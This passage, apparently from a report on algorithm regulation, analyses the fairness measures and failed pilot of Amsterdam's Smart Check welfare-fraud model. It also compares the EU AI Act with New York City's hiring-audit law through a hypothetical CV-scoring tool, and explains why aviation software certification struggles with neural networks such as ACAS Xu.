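The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of people whom caseworkers had chosen because something looked suspicious, so the sample was not representative. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective judgement. If staff had been quicker to find fault with some groups, the model could have learned to do the same.

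In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were as follows.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
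| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of applicants not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure non-Dutch people did about 30% worse, the figure the journalists reported. But someone whose application is in order would want to know the false positive rate, which was 70% higher for non-Dutch people. However, the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch person than when it flagged a non-Dutch person.

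These percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Both figures are so far above 7% that the table probably describes people already under suspicion, not ordinary applicants. In an ordinary group, where most people have done nothing wrong, the share and the rate would be much closer. The share is also easier to measure, because the city only has to investigate the people it flags. To calculate the rate, it would also need to know how many of the others had nothing wrong with their applications.

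The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, who showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a model works equally well for two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In each group, it flags 60% of the applications worth investigating and 10% of the others. The only difference is that group A has 100 applications worth investigating and group B has 400.

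| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 60 of 100 | 240 of 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 of 900 | 60 of 600 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | 9% | 6% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 20% |
| Flagged overall | 15% | 30% |

The model is fair by the first measure and unfair by the other three, though they disagree about which group it treats worse. If p is the proportion of a group worth investigating (the base rate), t the proportion of those applications that the model flags, and f the false positive rate, then

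false positive share = f (1 − p)

false discovery rate = f (1 − p) / [ f (1 − p) + t p ]

When t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, their false discovery rates must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Even a perfect model would flag the groups at different rates, just as the perfect loan model in the first section broke the four-fifths rule.

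If a city required equal false positive shares, the model could wrongly flag 90 people in group B instead of 60, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 15%. An innocent person in group B would then be more likely to be flagged than one in group A, but the city's measure would show no difference. At the base rates implied by Amsterdam's figures, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would be about 30% more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch applicant, even with equal shares.

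A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that less bias by one measure always means more by another. When base rates differ, the arithmetic rules out only closing all the gaps. The base rates are also uncertain, because they come from the judgements of the officials whose bias is in question.

In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a blog post named after the investigation, the statistician Andrew Gelman says he thinks people wrongly expect every measure of disparity to reach zero. He would put a value on each good and bad outcome, choose the system with the best total and perhaps compensate the people it misjudges. This would at least compare Smart Check with the caseworkers instead of with a perfect system, but somebody would still have to decide how many needless home visits are worth one correct rejection.

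### Changing the weights of past cases

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases were worth investigating, and 40 of 100 Western ones. Training adds up one penalty per case. Multiplying the penalties for the 60 non-Western cases by 0.83 and those for the other 40 by 1.25 makes each set count as 50 cases. The weights are reversed for the Western cases. Half of each group then counts as worth investigating, so using addresses or savings as a stand-in for nationality does less to reduce the total penalty.

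These numbers are invented, but the city's weights worked in the same direction. The model still didn't use nationality as an input, but the city needed it to calculate the weights. A design rule that barred nationality from training, as the imaginary rule barred postcodes, would have made this correction illegal.

In tests, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted. Internal testing also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The model also already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents, which the city hadn't looked for, and reweighting made the difference larger. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, mentions a project that the office carried out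 in consultation with Amsterdam's executive. A researcher on the project concluded that fairness formulas don't always work as promised and that much depends on the original data.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. The council argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that a model balanced for migrants as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

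### The pilot

In 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the city's register. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

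The city's account is more favourable. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, a municipal research site, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about performance. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published the underlying figures, which city officials had calculated from the pilot data. The accounts may disagree less about bias, since a gap can exist in the sample but be too uncertain to support a conclusion about the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't "definitely" rule out discrimination.

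De Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the council later backed the decision. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

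### What went wrong

The increase in investigations has a fairly simple explanation. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation gives scores that are too high for a population in which few do. If 7% is the right proportion for ordinary applications, the odds behind each score should shrink by a factor of

(0.07 / 0.93) / (0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.075

A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27. The correction reduces the odds to about 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. This estimate is rough because 7% is the proportion that caseworkers flagged, not the true proportion, and because past investigations differ from ordinary applications in other ways too. But it supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low. The city could easily have raised it.

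The reversal of the bias is much harder to explain. A low threshold produces more errors, but it has no obvious reason to shift them from one group to another. Biased labels could explain the first model's errors, but the city trained both versions on the same labels, and the second version looked balanced by nationality until the pilot.

Perhaps the reweighting overcorrected. It cancelled a difference between Western and non-Western people in past investigations, and caseworkers may have had different reasons for investigating each group. If the difference was smaller among all applicants, the correction would have made the model wrongly flag too many Dutch people. That could explain the result for nationality, but probably not the one for gender, because the city hadn't reweighted by gender and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged more men in the earlier tests. So something else must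 have differed between the tests and the pilot, such as the mix of applicants, how investigators judged them, or luck.

Chance could plausibly explain the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Even if the model treated both equally, about one pilot in six would show a gap at least this large by chance. If errors were twice as common, at 20% and 24.4%, about one in thirty would. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the city couldn't promise a fair result, but weaker evidence that the model was biased against women.

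### What reviewers could have found before the pilot

A reviewer with only the documentation could have spotted the threshold problem by comparing the share of cases worth investigating in the training data with the share that caseworkers normally flagged. The reviewer could also have seen that the model was trained on people already under suspicion but would be applied to everyone, and warned that its errors might change as a result. But the reviewer could not have predicted which groups would suffer.

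Documents alone wouldn't have been enough to check the labels, but she could have asked two investigators to judge the same old cases independently and counted how often they disagreed. To find the problem for parents, she would have needed access to the data and the idea of looking for it. After the story appeared, the city confirmed that its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children.

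She could also have calculated whether the pilot was large enough. With the error levels in the example above, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference between men and women, four times as many as it had. The pilot also had no proper comparison if the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, as Lighthouse Reports writes. (According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications.) In a better test, the model would have scored new applications in the background while caseworkers screened them as usual, and the city would have investigated a random sample of applicants, flagged or not. Some people would have been investigated needlessly, but the test would have revealed the false positive rate and the cases that both the model and the caseworkers missed.

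The city later planned something similar for its human process. In a draft letter to the council (City of Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink proposed adding random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias influences enforcement.

A design review could not have found the reversal, because it appeared only in decisions about new applicants. The auditors did find, though, that the city's rules for managing algorithms gave sufficient attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks. The city noted this in its October 2023 reply to its audit office, City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and agreed to improve its handling of bias. With Smart Check, the most useful parts of the process were measuring the results and being willing to stop. Without them, the city would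 probably have kept using a model that met all of its design requirements.

### An audit without personal data

The journalists had asked for Smart Check's code and documents in early 2023, and the city handed them over immediately, along with several versions of the model. This gave them white-box access and much of the related documentation. They could invent an applicant and see how the model would score her. But they couldn't measure bias without data on real applicants, which European data protection law didn't allow the city to share.

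The reporters audited the model remotely. They wrote the tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. For each group, the totals showed how many people the model had flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, passed correctly and passed wrongly. The reporters received these totals for eight characteristics, including gender, citizenship and parenthood. The totals covered the training data, the first test and the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting. Anyone can use the four numbers for each group to calculate every fairness measure in this section, including those the city hadn't chosen, which is how the reporters found the growing gap for parents.

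Regulators could use the same method where privacy law keeps them from the records. Its weakness compared with an ordinary inspection is that the city could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with confidential internal reports. A regulator could reduce the risk by sending an official to watch the code run, or by adding invented applicants whose results the regulator already knows. The method also produces only the totals requested in advance, so the reporters would have needed a separate count for migrant women to test de Zwart's worry about them. In an earlier investigation of Rotterdam's welfare algorithm, Lighthouse Reports spent two years seeking the training data, the model file and the code. With those, a reporter can follow up a surprising result without asking the city to run anything.

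The audit also exposed a problem with the city's records. When officials repeated parts of their analysis, they couldn't reproduce the original split of past cases into training and test sets. Without that split, nobody can be sure that the test cases weren't also used in training, and a model usually looks more accurate on cases it was trained on. The results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were essentially the same.

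The public register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still contains the claims from before the pilot that it treats almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do and is better at choosing whom to investigate. The city would have passed an inspection that checked only whether it had published an entry. A stricter rule could require developers to save the data split, code and settings behind every result they publish, and to update the entry when new results contradict it. An inspector could check the first duty by running the saved code again, and the second by comparing the entry with the latest evaluation.

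## Hiring software: the EU's design duties and New York City's outcome audit

Amsterdam set its own rules for Smart Check and could drop the model when the results were bad. Private companies have less reason to test hiring software so openly, and two laws are meant to make them do so. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out how developers must build, test and document this software, but these duties don't apply until December 2027. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to publish how their software's results differ by race and sex.

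A hypothetical example helps compare the laws. A company in Lyon sells employers in Europe and New York a tool called Sift, which scores CVs from 0 to 100. The company trained it on past applications to predict whether a recruiter would invite the applicant to an interview. Its inputs exclude names, photographs and dates of birth. But the recruiters had tended to pass over people with gaps in their employment, who were more often women, and Sift learned to score them lower without the company's knowledge. The effect is strongest among well-qualified applicants. When 500 men and 500 women apply to one employer, 255 men and 245 women score above the median, but the top 100, whom the employer interviews, are 65 men and 35 women.

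### What the AI Act requires of the developer

The AI Act classes software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk because of its purpose. The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A tool that scores CVs almost certainly does. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

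Article 9 requires a risk management system. The company in Lyon must identify the risks Sift poses to people's rights, reduce them, and test Sift against measures and thresholds the company has set in advance. It must keep doing this as long as Sift is in use. The Act doesn't specify the measures or thresholds, and the company itself judges when the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the kind of management-based rule Coglianese prefers.

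Under Article 10, on data governance, the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also examine the data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any it finds. This duty is probably the part of the Act most likely to expose Sift's bias before the product goes on sale. But the company could easily miss the bias, because half the applicants in its data are women and the data therefore look representative. The bias is in the labels, and to find it someone would have to compare how often recruiters invited men and women with similar qualifications.

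The remaining technical duties are narrower. Sift must record events automatically while it runs (Article 12). If the log includes every score, an investigator could reconstruct how Sift ranked the people an employer rejected. The company must also design Sift so that a recruiter can understand its limits and disregard or reverse its results (Article 14). A recruiter can overrule Sift on the 100 people on the list, but is unlikely to look for the woman in 130th place.

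Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't give a number, and the company must state Sift's accuracy in the instructions for use. That accuracy is measured as agreement with the recruiters' decisions in the data, so correcting the bias against career gaps might make Sift look less accurate.

### Three entries in the technical file

Article 11 requires the company to write technical documentation before it sells Sift, and Annex IV lists the contents. When the Act was still a proposal, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, observed that such documentation makes development more transparent but leaves providers a lot of room in how they build a system. Sift's file shows how much room. Annex IV asks, among other things, for the main design choices and what the system optimises. The company might write:

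> Sift predicts the probability that a recruiter will invite an applicant to an interview. We chose invitations as the label because employers hire too few applicants to train on. Names, photographs and dates of birth are not inputs. Length of experience and time since the last job are among the ten most influential inputs.

An inspector learns from this that the label is a human judgement and that Sift uses inputs related to career gaps, but not whether the recruiters judged fairly or how much a gap hurts an otherwise strong applicant's chances.

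Annex IV also asks where the training data came from and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them.

> The data are 300,000 applications to 40 employers in France, Germany and the Netherlands between 2019 and 2024. We removed duplicates and CVs that our software could not read. In a sample of 5,000 applications, 49% came from women.

The entry doesn't identify the applicants whose CVs the software couldn't read. A disproportionate number may have had foreign qualifications or unusual careers. The entry also doesn't include the applicants' ethnic origin, which the company probably doesn't know, or show whether these 40 employers resemble a Polish hospital that buys Sift next year to recruit nurses.

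A third entry covers testing, including the measures the company used for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory effects.

> We tested Sift on 30,000 applications that we had not used in training. An invited applicant scored higher than a rejected one 81% of the time. Scores were above the median for 51% of men and 49% of women. We found no significant bias.

Every sentence in this entry is true except perhaps the last. The company compared men and women at the median, but its customers interview the top tenth. It could have calculated the figure for the top tenth from the same data.

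A company could probably meet Annex IV with entries like these and never discover the problem. The entries are still useful to an expert who reads them sceptically, much as the validation documents under SR 11-7 were useful to bank examiners. She would know at once to ask about the recruiters' decisions and the top of the ranking.

The file would be thinner if Sift relied on another company's language model, because the company in Lyon might never have seen the data behind that model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that Sift's developer needs to comply. (The model's developer has a separate duty to publish a summary of its training data.)

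### Who checks the file

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of hiring software does the first check itself. It assesses its system against the requirements, signs a declaration that the system conforms and registers it in an EU database. The Act lists several stand-alone uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, but only biometric systems on that list can need an outside assessor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments better known as the digital omnibus, left this arrangement in place. Mökander and colleagues had wanted stronger safeguards around internal checks, and verifiable criteria instead of vague concepts.

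Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply those criteria. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority can dispute this, but it has to make the case. A good standard on bias would require Sift's developer to report results at the cut-off that employers actually use. If the standard only required the company to choose a measure and justify it, a company that chose and justified the median would be presumed to comply.

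The standards are late, which the European Union gave as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with the slow creation of national authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also says the postponement is meant to get standards and guidance to companies before the duties start. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready. Providers would then have to decide for themselves what "sufficiently representative" means and be prepared to defend their answer.

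Under Article 74, a provider must give national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as they need it for their work. The access can be remote. To get source code, an authority must make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

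This order makes sense for a tool like Sift. Its source code would show how the company trained a model, but nobody could find the bias against career gaps by reading it. With the training data, an inspector could compare recruiters' decisions about men and women directly. EU product law also lets authorities obtain and test products, so the inspector could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap.

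However, she needs a reason to choose Sift. The Act doesn't oblige an authority to read the file of any particular hiring tool, and a woman who ranked 130th can't know that a career break put her there. Bodies that enforce equality law may notice a pattern in complaints, and the Act gives them access to the documentation too. Since the omnibus, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider if necessary and pass it on without undue delay. If one company had developed both Sift and the model it runs on, the supervisor could also be the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models.

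### What the digital omnibus changed

The duties for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted the omnibus, which delayed them until 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028.

For existing tools, the delay may last much longer. A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, this exemption covers the type and model of a system, not just the copies already sold. If Sift goes on sale in November 2027, the company can keep selling it to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A rival that launches a similar tool two months later has to comply from the first day. Systems intended for public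 authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Retraining Sift on newer applications could change its rankings considerably while leaving the inputs, objective and code unchanged. The omnibus doesn't settle whether that counts as a significant change of design. If retraining doesn't count, companies could go on updating old models for years without documenting them under Annex IV.

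The omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law gives special protection to data such as ethnic origin, health and religion, so a company may have no lawful way to check for ethnic bias. The AI Act already had an exception for providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a replaces it with a broader one that also covers organisations that use such systems, and other AI, if the processing is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The company must show that other data wouldn't be enough, restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Data on sex doesn't have this special protection, so Sift's developer doesn't need the exception to find the bias in this example.

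One condition is that the sensitive data may not go to any other party. On a plain reading, an employer that had collected data on its applicants' ethnic origin for this purpose couldn't pass it to Sift's developer or to an outside auditor. An auditor could still write the tests and let the employer run them, as the reporters did in Amsterdam.

Other changes reduce the paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger firms, may complete a simplified version of the Annex IV documentation. A provider that considers its tool exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it and document its reasons, which authorities can request. But it no longer has to summarize those reasons in the register, so the public can't look them up.

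### New York's impact ratio

Local Law 144 regulates the use of hiring tools rather than their design. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless they make sure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The tool's developer has no duties under the law.

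The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines by comparing each group with the one that does best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most often selected group

Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose 800 people apply for jobs and a tool selects 150 of them for interviews.

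| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 80 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 70 | 17.5% | 0.88 |
| White | 600 | 117 | 19.5% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 33 | 16.5% | 0.85 |
| White men | 300 | 60 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 20 | 20% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 57 | 19% | 0.95 |
| Black women | 100 | 13 | 13% | 0.65 |

Every ratio passes the four-fifths rule when applicants are grouped by sex or race alone. Only the categories that combine the two show how rarely the tool selects Black women, so requiring them is a strength of the law. But with groups this small, chance can change the results. If the tool's true selection rate for Black women were 20%, it would still select 13 or fewer out of 100 about one time in twenty.

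Sift scores people instead of selecting them, and for such tools the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. For Sift that is 51% of men and 49% of women, so the employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.96. But 13% of men and 7% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.54.

Sift is an extreme case, but using the median makes ordinary tools look fairer too. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, and women's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. About 11.7% of men and 8.3% of women score in the top tenth, a ratio of 0.70. The tool is therefore above the four-fifths line by the city's measure, but falls below it when an employer interviews only one applicant in ten.

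The law also leaves important choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process, or how the auditor should get access to the algorithm. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software for these audits, and the problems they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* include data quality, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself. The law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability.

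Finally, the law requires employers to measure and publish an outcome but not to achieve a particular one, so it is not an outcome rule in the full sense. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied and can keep using the tool. Other employment discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio could become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Employers who decide that the law doesn't apply

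The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives equal weight to Sift's score and a recruiter's opinion is outside the law, even if another employer has to publish an audit of the same product. Human oversight of the kind the AI Act requires could therefore help take a tool outside New York's law. The employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

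*Null Compliance* (2024) provides the best evidence on how employers use this freedom. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers, ending up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

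These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. Some of the 373 without a report may not have used a covered tool, 124 of the 391 had no open job in the city at the time, and some employers may have sent notices by email. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer broke the law or had nothing to report, which is the problem the study's title refers to. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

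The published reports looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

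Employers have a clear motive to withhold bad audit results. The city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Selective publication explains the results better than the idea that nearly every tool is fair, though *Null Compliance* doesn't prove that employers hid bad audits. Using the median probably contributed to the results too.

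The published reports also leave out many of the people most at risk. The rules let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, most of them for indigenous groups.

The remaining reports were little help to applicants. Even trained students often failed to find a report within half an hour, and none of the reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool.

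### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and judged the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's account, the city's department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These are possible breaches of the duties to audit and publish, so they don't show how many of the tools were biased.

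The department relied on complaints, but few could have reached it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls went to the wrong place. Applicants also can't complain about a missing audit unless they know the employer used a covered tool. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports, and said it would interview employers and, where appropriate, ask them to demonstrate their tools.

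Enforcement may be getting tougher. The department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since early 2026, and it has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use and notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. *Null Compliance* had described Local Law 144 as giving the department no powers to investigate on its own initiative, so the department's general powers may matter more than the law itself. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

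### Which law would find a biased tool first

Of the two laws, only New York's applies until December 2027, alongside general laws on discrimination and data protection. After that, both will require testing before a new tool is used on applicants. Sift's developer will have to test it before putting it on the European market, and an employer in New York will need an audit before using it. If the employer has no records of its own, the audit can use test data or data on other employers' applicants.

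New York's audit would miss the bias in Sift because the bias doesn't show up at the median. Under the AI Act, the developer might find it, since it has the necessary data and a legal duty to look for discrimination. It would then have to address the bias, and could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it didn't meet its obligations. But a developer that tests only at the median can truthfully report that it found nothing. The developer must also monitor Sift's performance after the sale, which could reveal the gap in interviews if employers send back their results.

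Now suppose the bias ran through the whole ranking, so that 300 of the 500 men but only 200 of the 500 women scored above the median. The impact ratio would be 0.67, and a journalist or an applicant's lawyer could find it on the employer's website without understanding the model. Sift's developer would probably notice a gap this large too, but it could decide that the remaining risk was acceptable, and outsiders might not learn of it unless an authority asked for the file. New York's method should therefore expose crude bias by race or sex sooner, as long as employers have to publish the result, which they can now avoid too easily.

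The AI Act is better suited than New York's audit to finding the causes of disparities, and to addressing discrimination that the audit leaves out, such as discrimination based on age or disability. An impact ratio can't distinguish a biased label from a real difference in qualifications, or show which input to change. Someone with the training data and the test reports might be able to do both.

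Many of New York's problems have fairly simple remedies. *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover tools according to their purpose, whatever weight an employer claims to give them, which is roughly what the AI Act does. It also suggests collecting audit reports centrally in a common format and setting a minimum impact ratio. The city could also require auditors to calculate the ratio at the cut-off each employer uses. The EU could require hiring software providers to publish their test results by group, since Annex IV already requires them to record the measures they used.

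Neither law requires an employer to publish how applicants fare when people read the CVs. Sift learned its bias from human recruiters, whose own ratio could be worse, but an applicant who sees only Sift's ratio of 0.75 might reasonably prefer a human recruiter.

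## Aircraft software: certifying a component that was trained

The developer of a hiring tool can put it on the European market after checking its own work, but an aircraft manufacturer must first convince a public authority that the aircraft is safe. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Both have long regulated how companies develop software, because the failures that worry them most are too rare to measure.

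### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

For large passenger aircraft, the authorities expect any failure that would probably kill many people to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer might try to show this by flying the aircraft and waiting. If failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

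To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, the manufacturer needs a test so long that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 3 / λ

With λ at one in a billion, T is 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log that many, and strictly speaking, each software update would require a new test. A more realistic test of 10,000 hours without a failure shows only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 hours, a limit 300,000 times too high. Simulators are faster, but they show only how the software behaves in situations somebody thought to simulate.

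The manufacturer works out what would happen if a function failed, and the answer determines the software's assurance level, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure would not affect safety). The higher the level, the more evidence the manufacturer must provide about how it developed and checked the software. The authorities ask for this evidence rather than a measured failure rate.

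### From requirement to code

The usual standard for this evidence is DO-178C, which the FAA and EASA both accept. Engineers write down what the program must do, break this into detailed requirements, and write code for each one. They keep records that link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An inspector can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves.

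For example, a requirement might read: "The software shall sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its flaps set for landing and its landing gear up." The code is one line:

warning = (altitude < 500) AND (flaps set for landing) AND (gear up)

At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough.

| Below 500 feet | Flaps set for landing | Gear up | Warning |
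|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Engineers also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. They derive the tests from the requirements, so if no test reaches a line, either a test is missing or the line does something the requirements don't call for. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false.

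None of this produces a failure rate. The method rests on the idea that a program is unlikely to behave unexpectedly if people can account for every line, and the main support for that idea is long experience.

### Why this fails for a neural network

The code that runs a simple neural network is very short. For nearly every layer, the computer calculates

output = max(0, W × input + b)

where W and b contain the layer's weights. An engineer can trace this line to a requirement to run the network, and test that it multiplies correctly. But the same line would run a network that steers an aircraft away from a collision and one that steers it into a collision. The difference is in the weights.

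The link from requirements to code is the first to break. Engineers may require the network to advise a sharp right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Training may produce a network that does this, but no particular group of weights implements that requirement, because the same weights also affect the advice in other situations. Nor can engineers trace a weight back to a requirement. If an inspector asks why a weight is −0.38 and not 0.12, they can only answer that training produced that value.

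Code coverage becomes useless as well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input passes through every layer. But the network has something like branches. Each node either passes on a positive number or outputs zero, and each combination of active and inactive nodes gives a different formula. A network with 300 nodes could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a single test exercises only one of them.

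### ACAS Xu and the first large proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers calculated in advance the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained neural networks to approximate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes.

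Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance between the aircraft, each aircraft's speed and two angles. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

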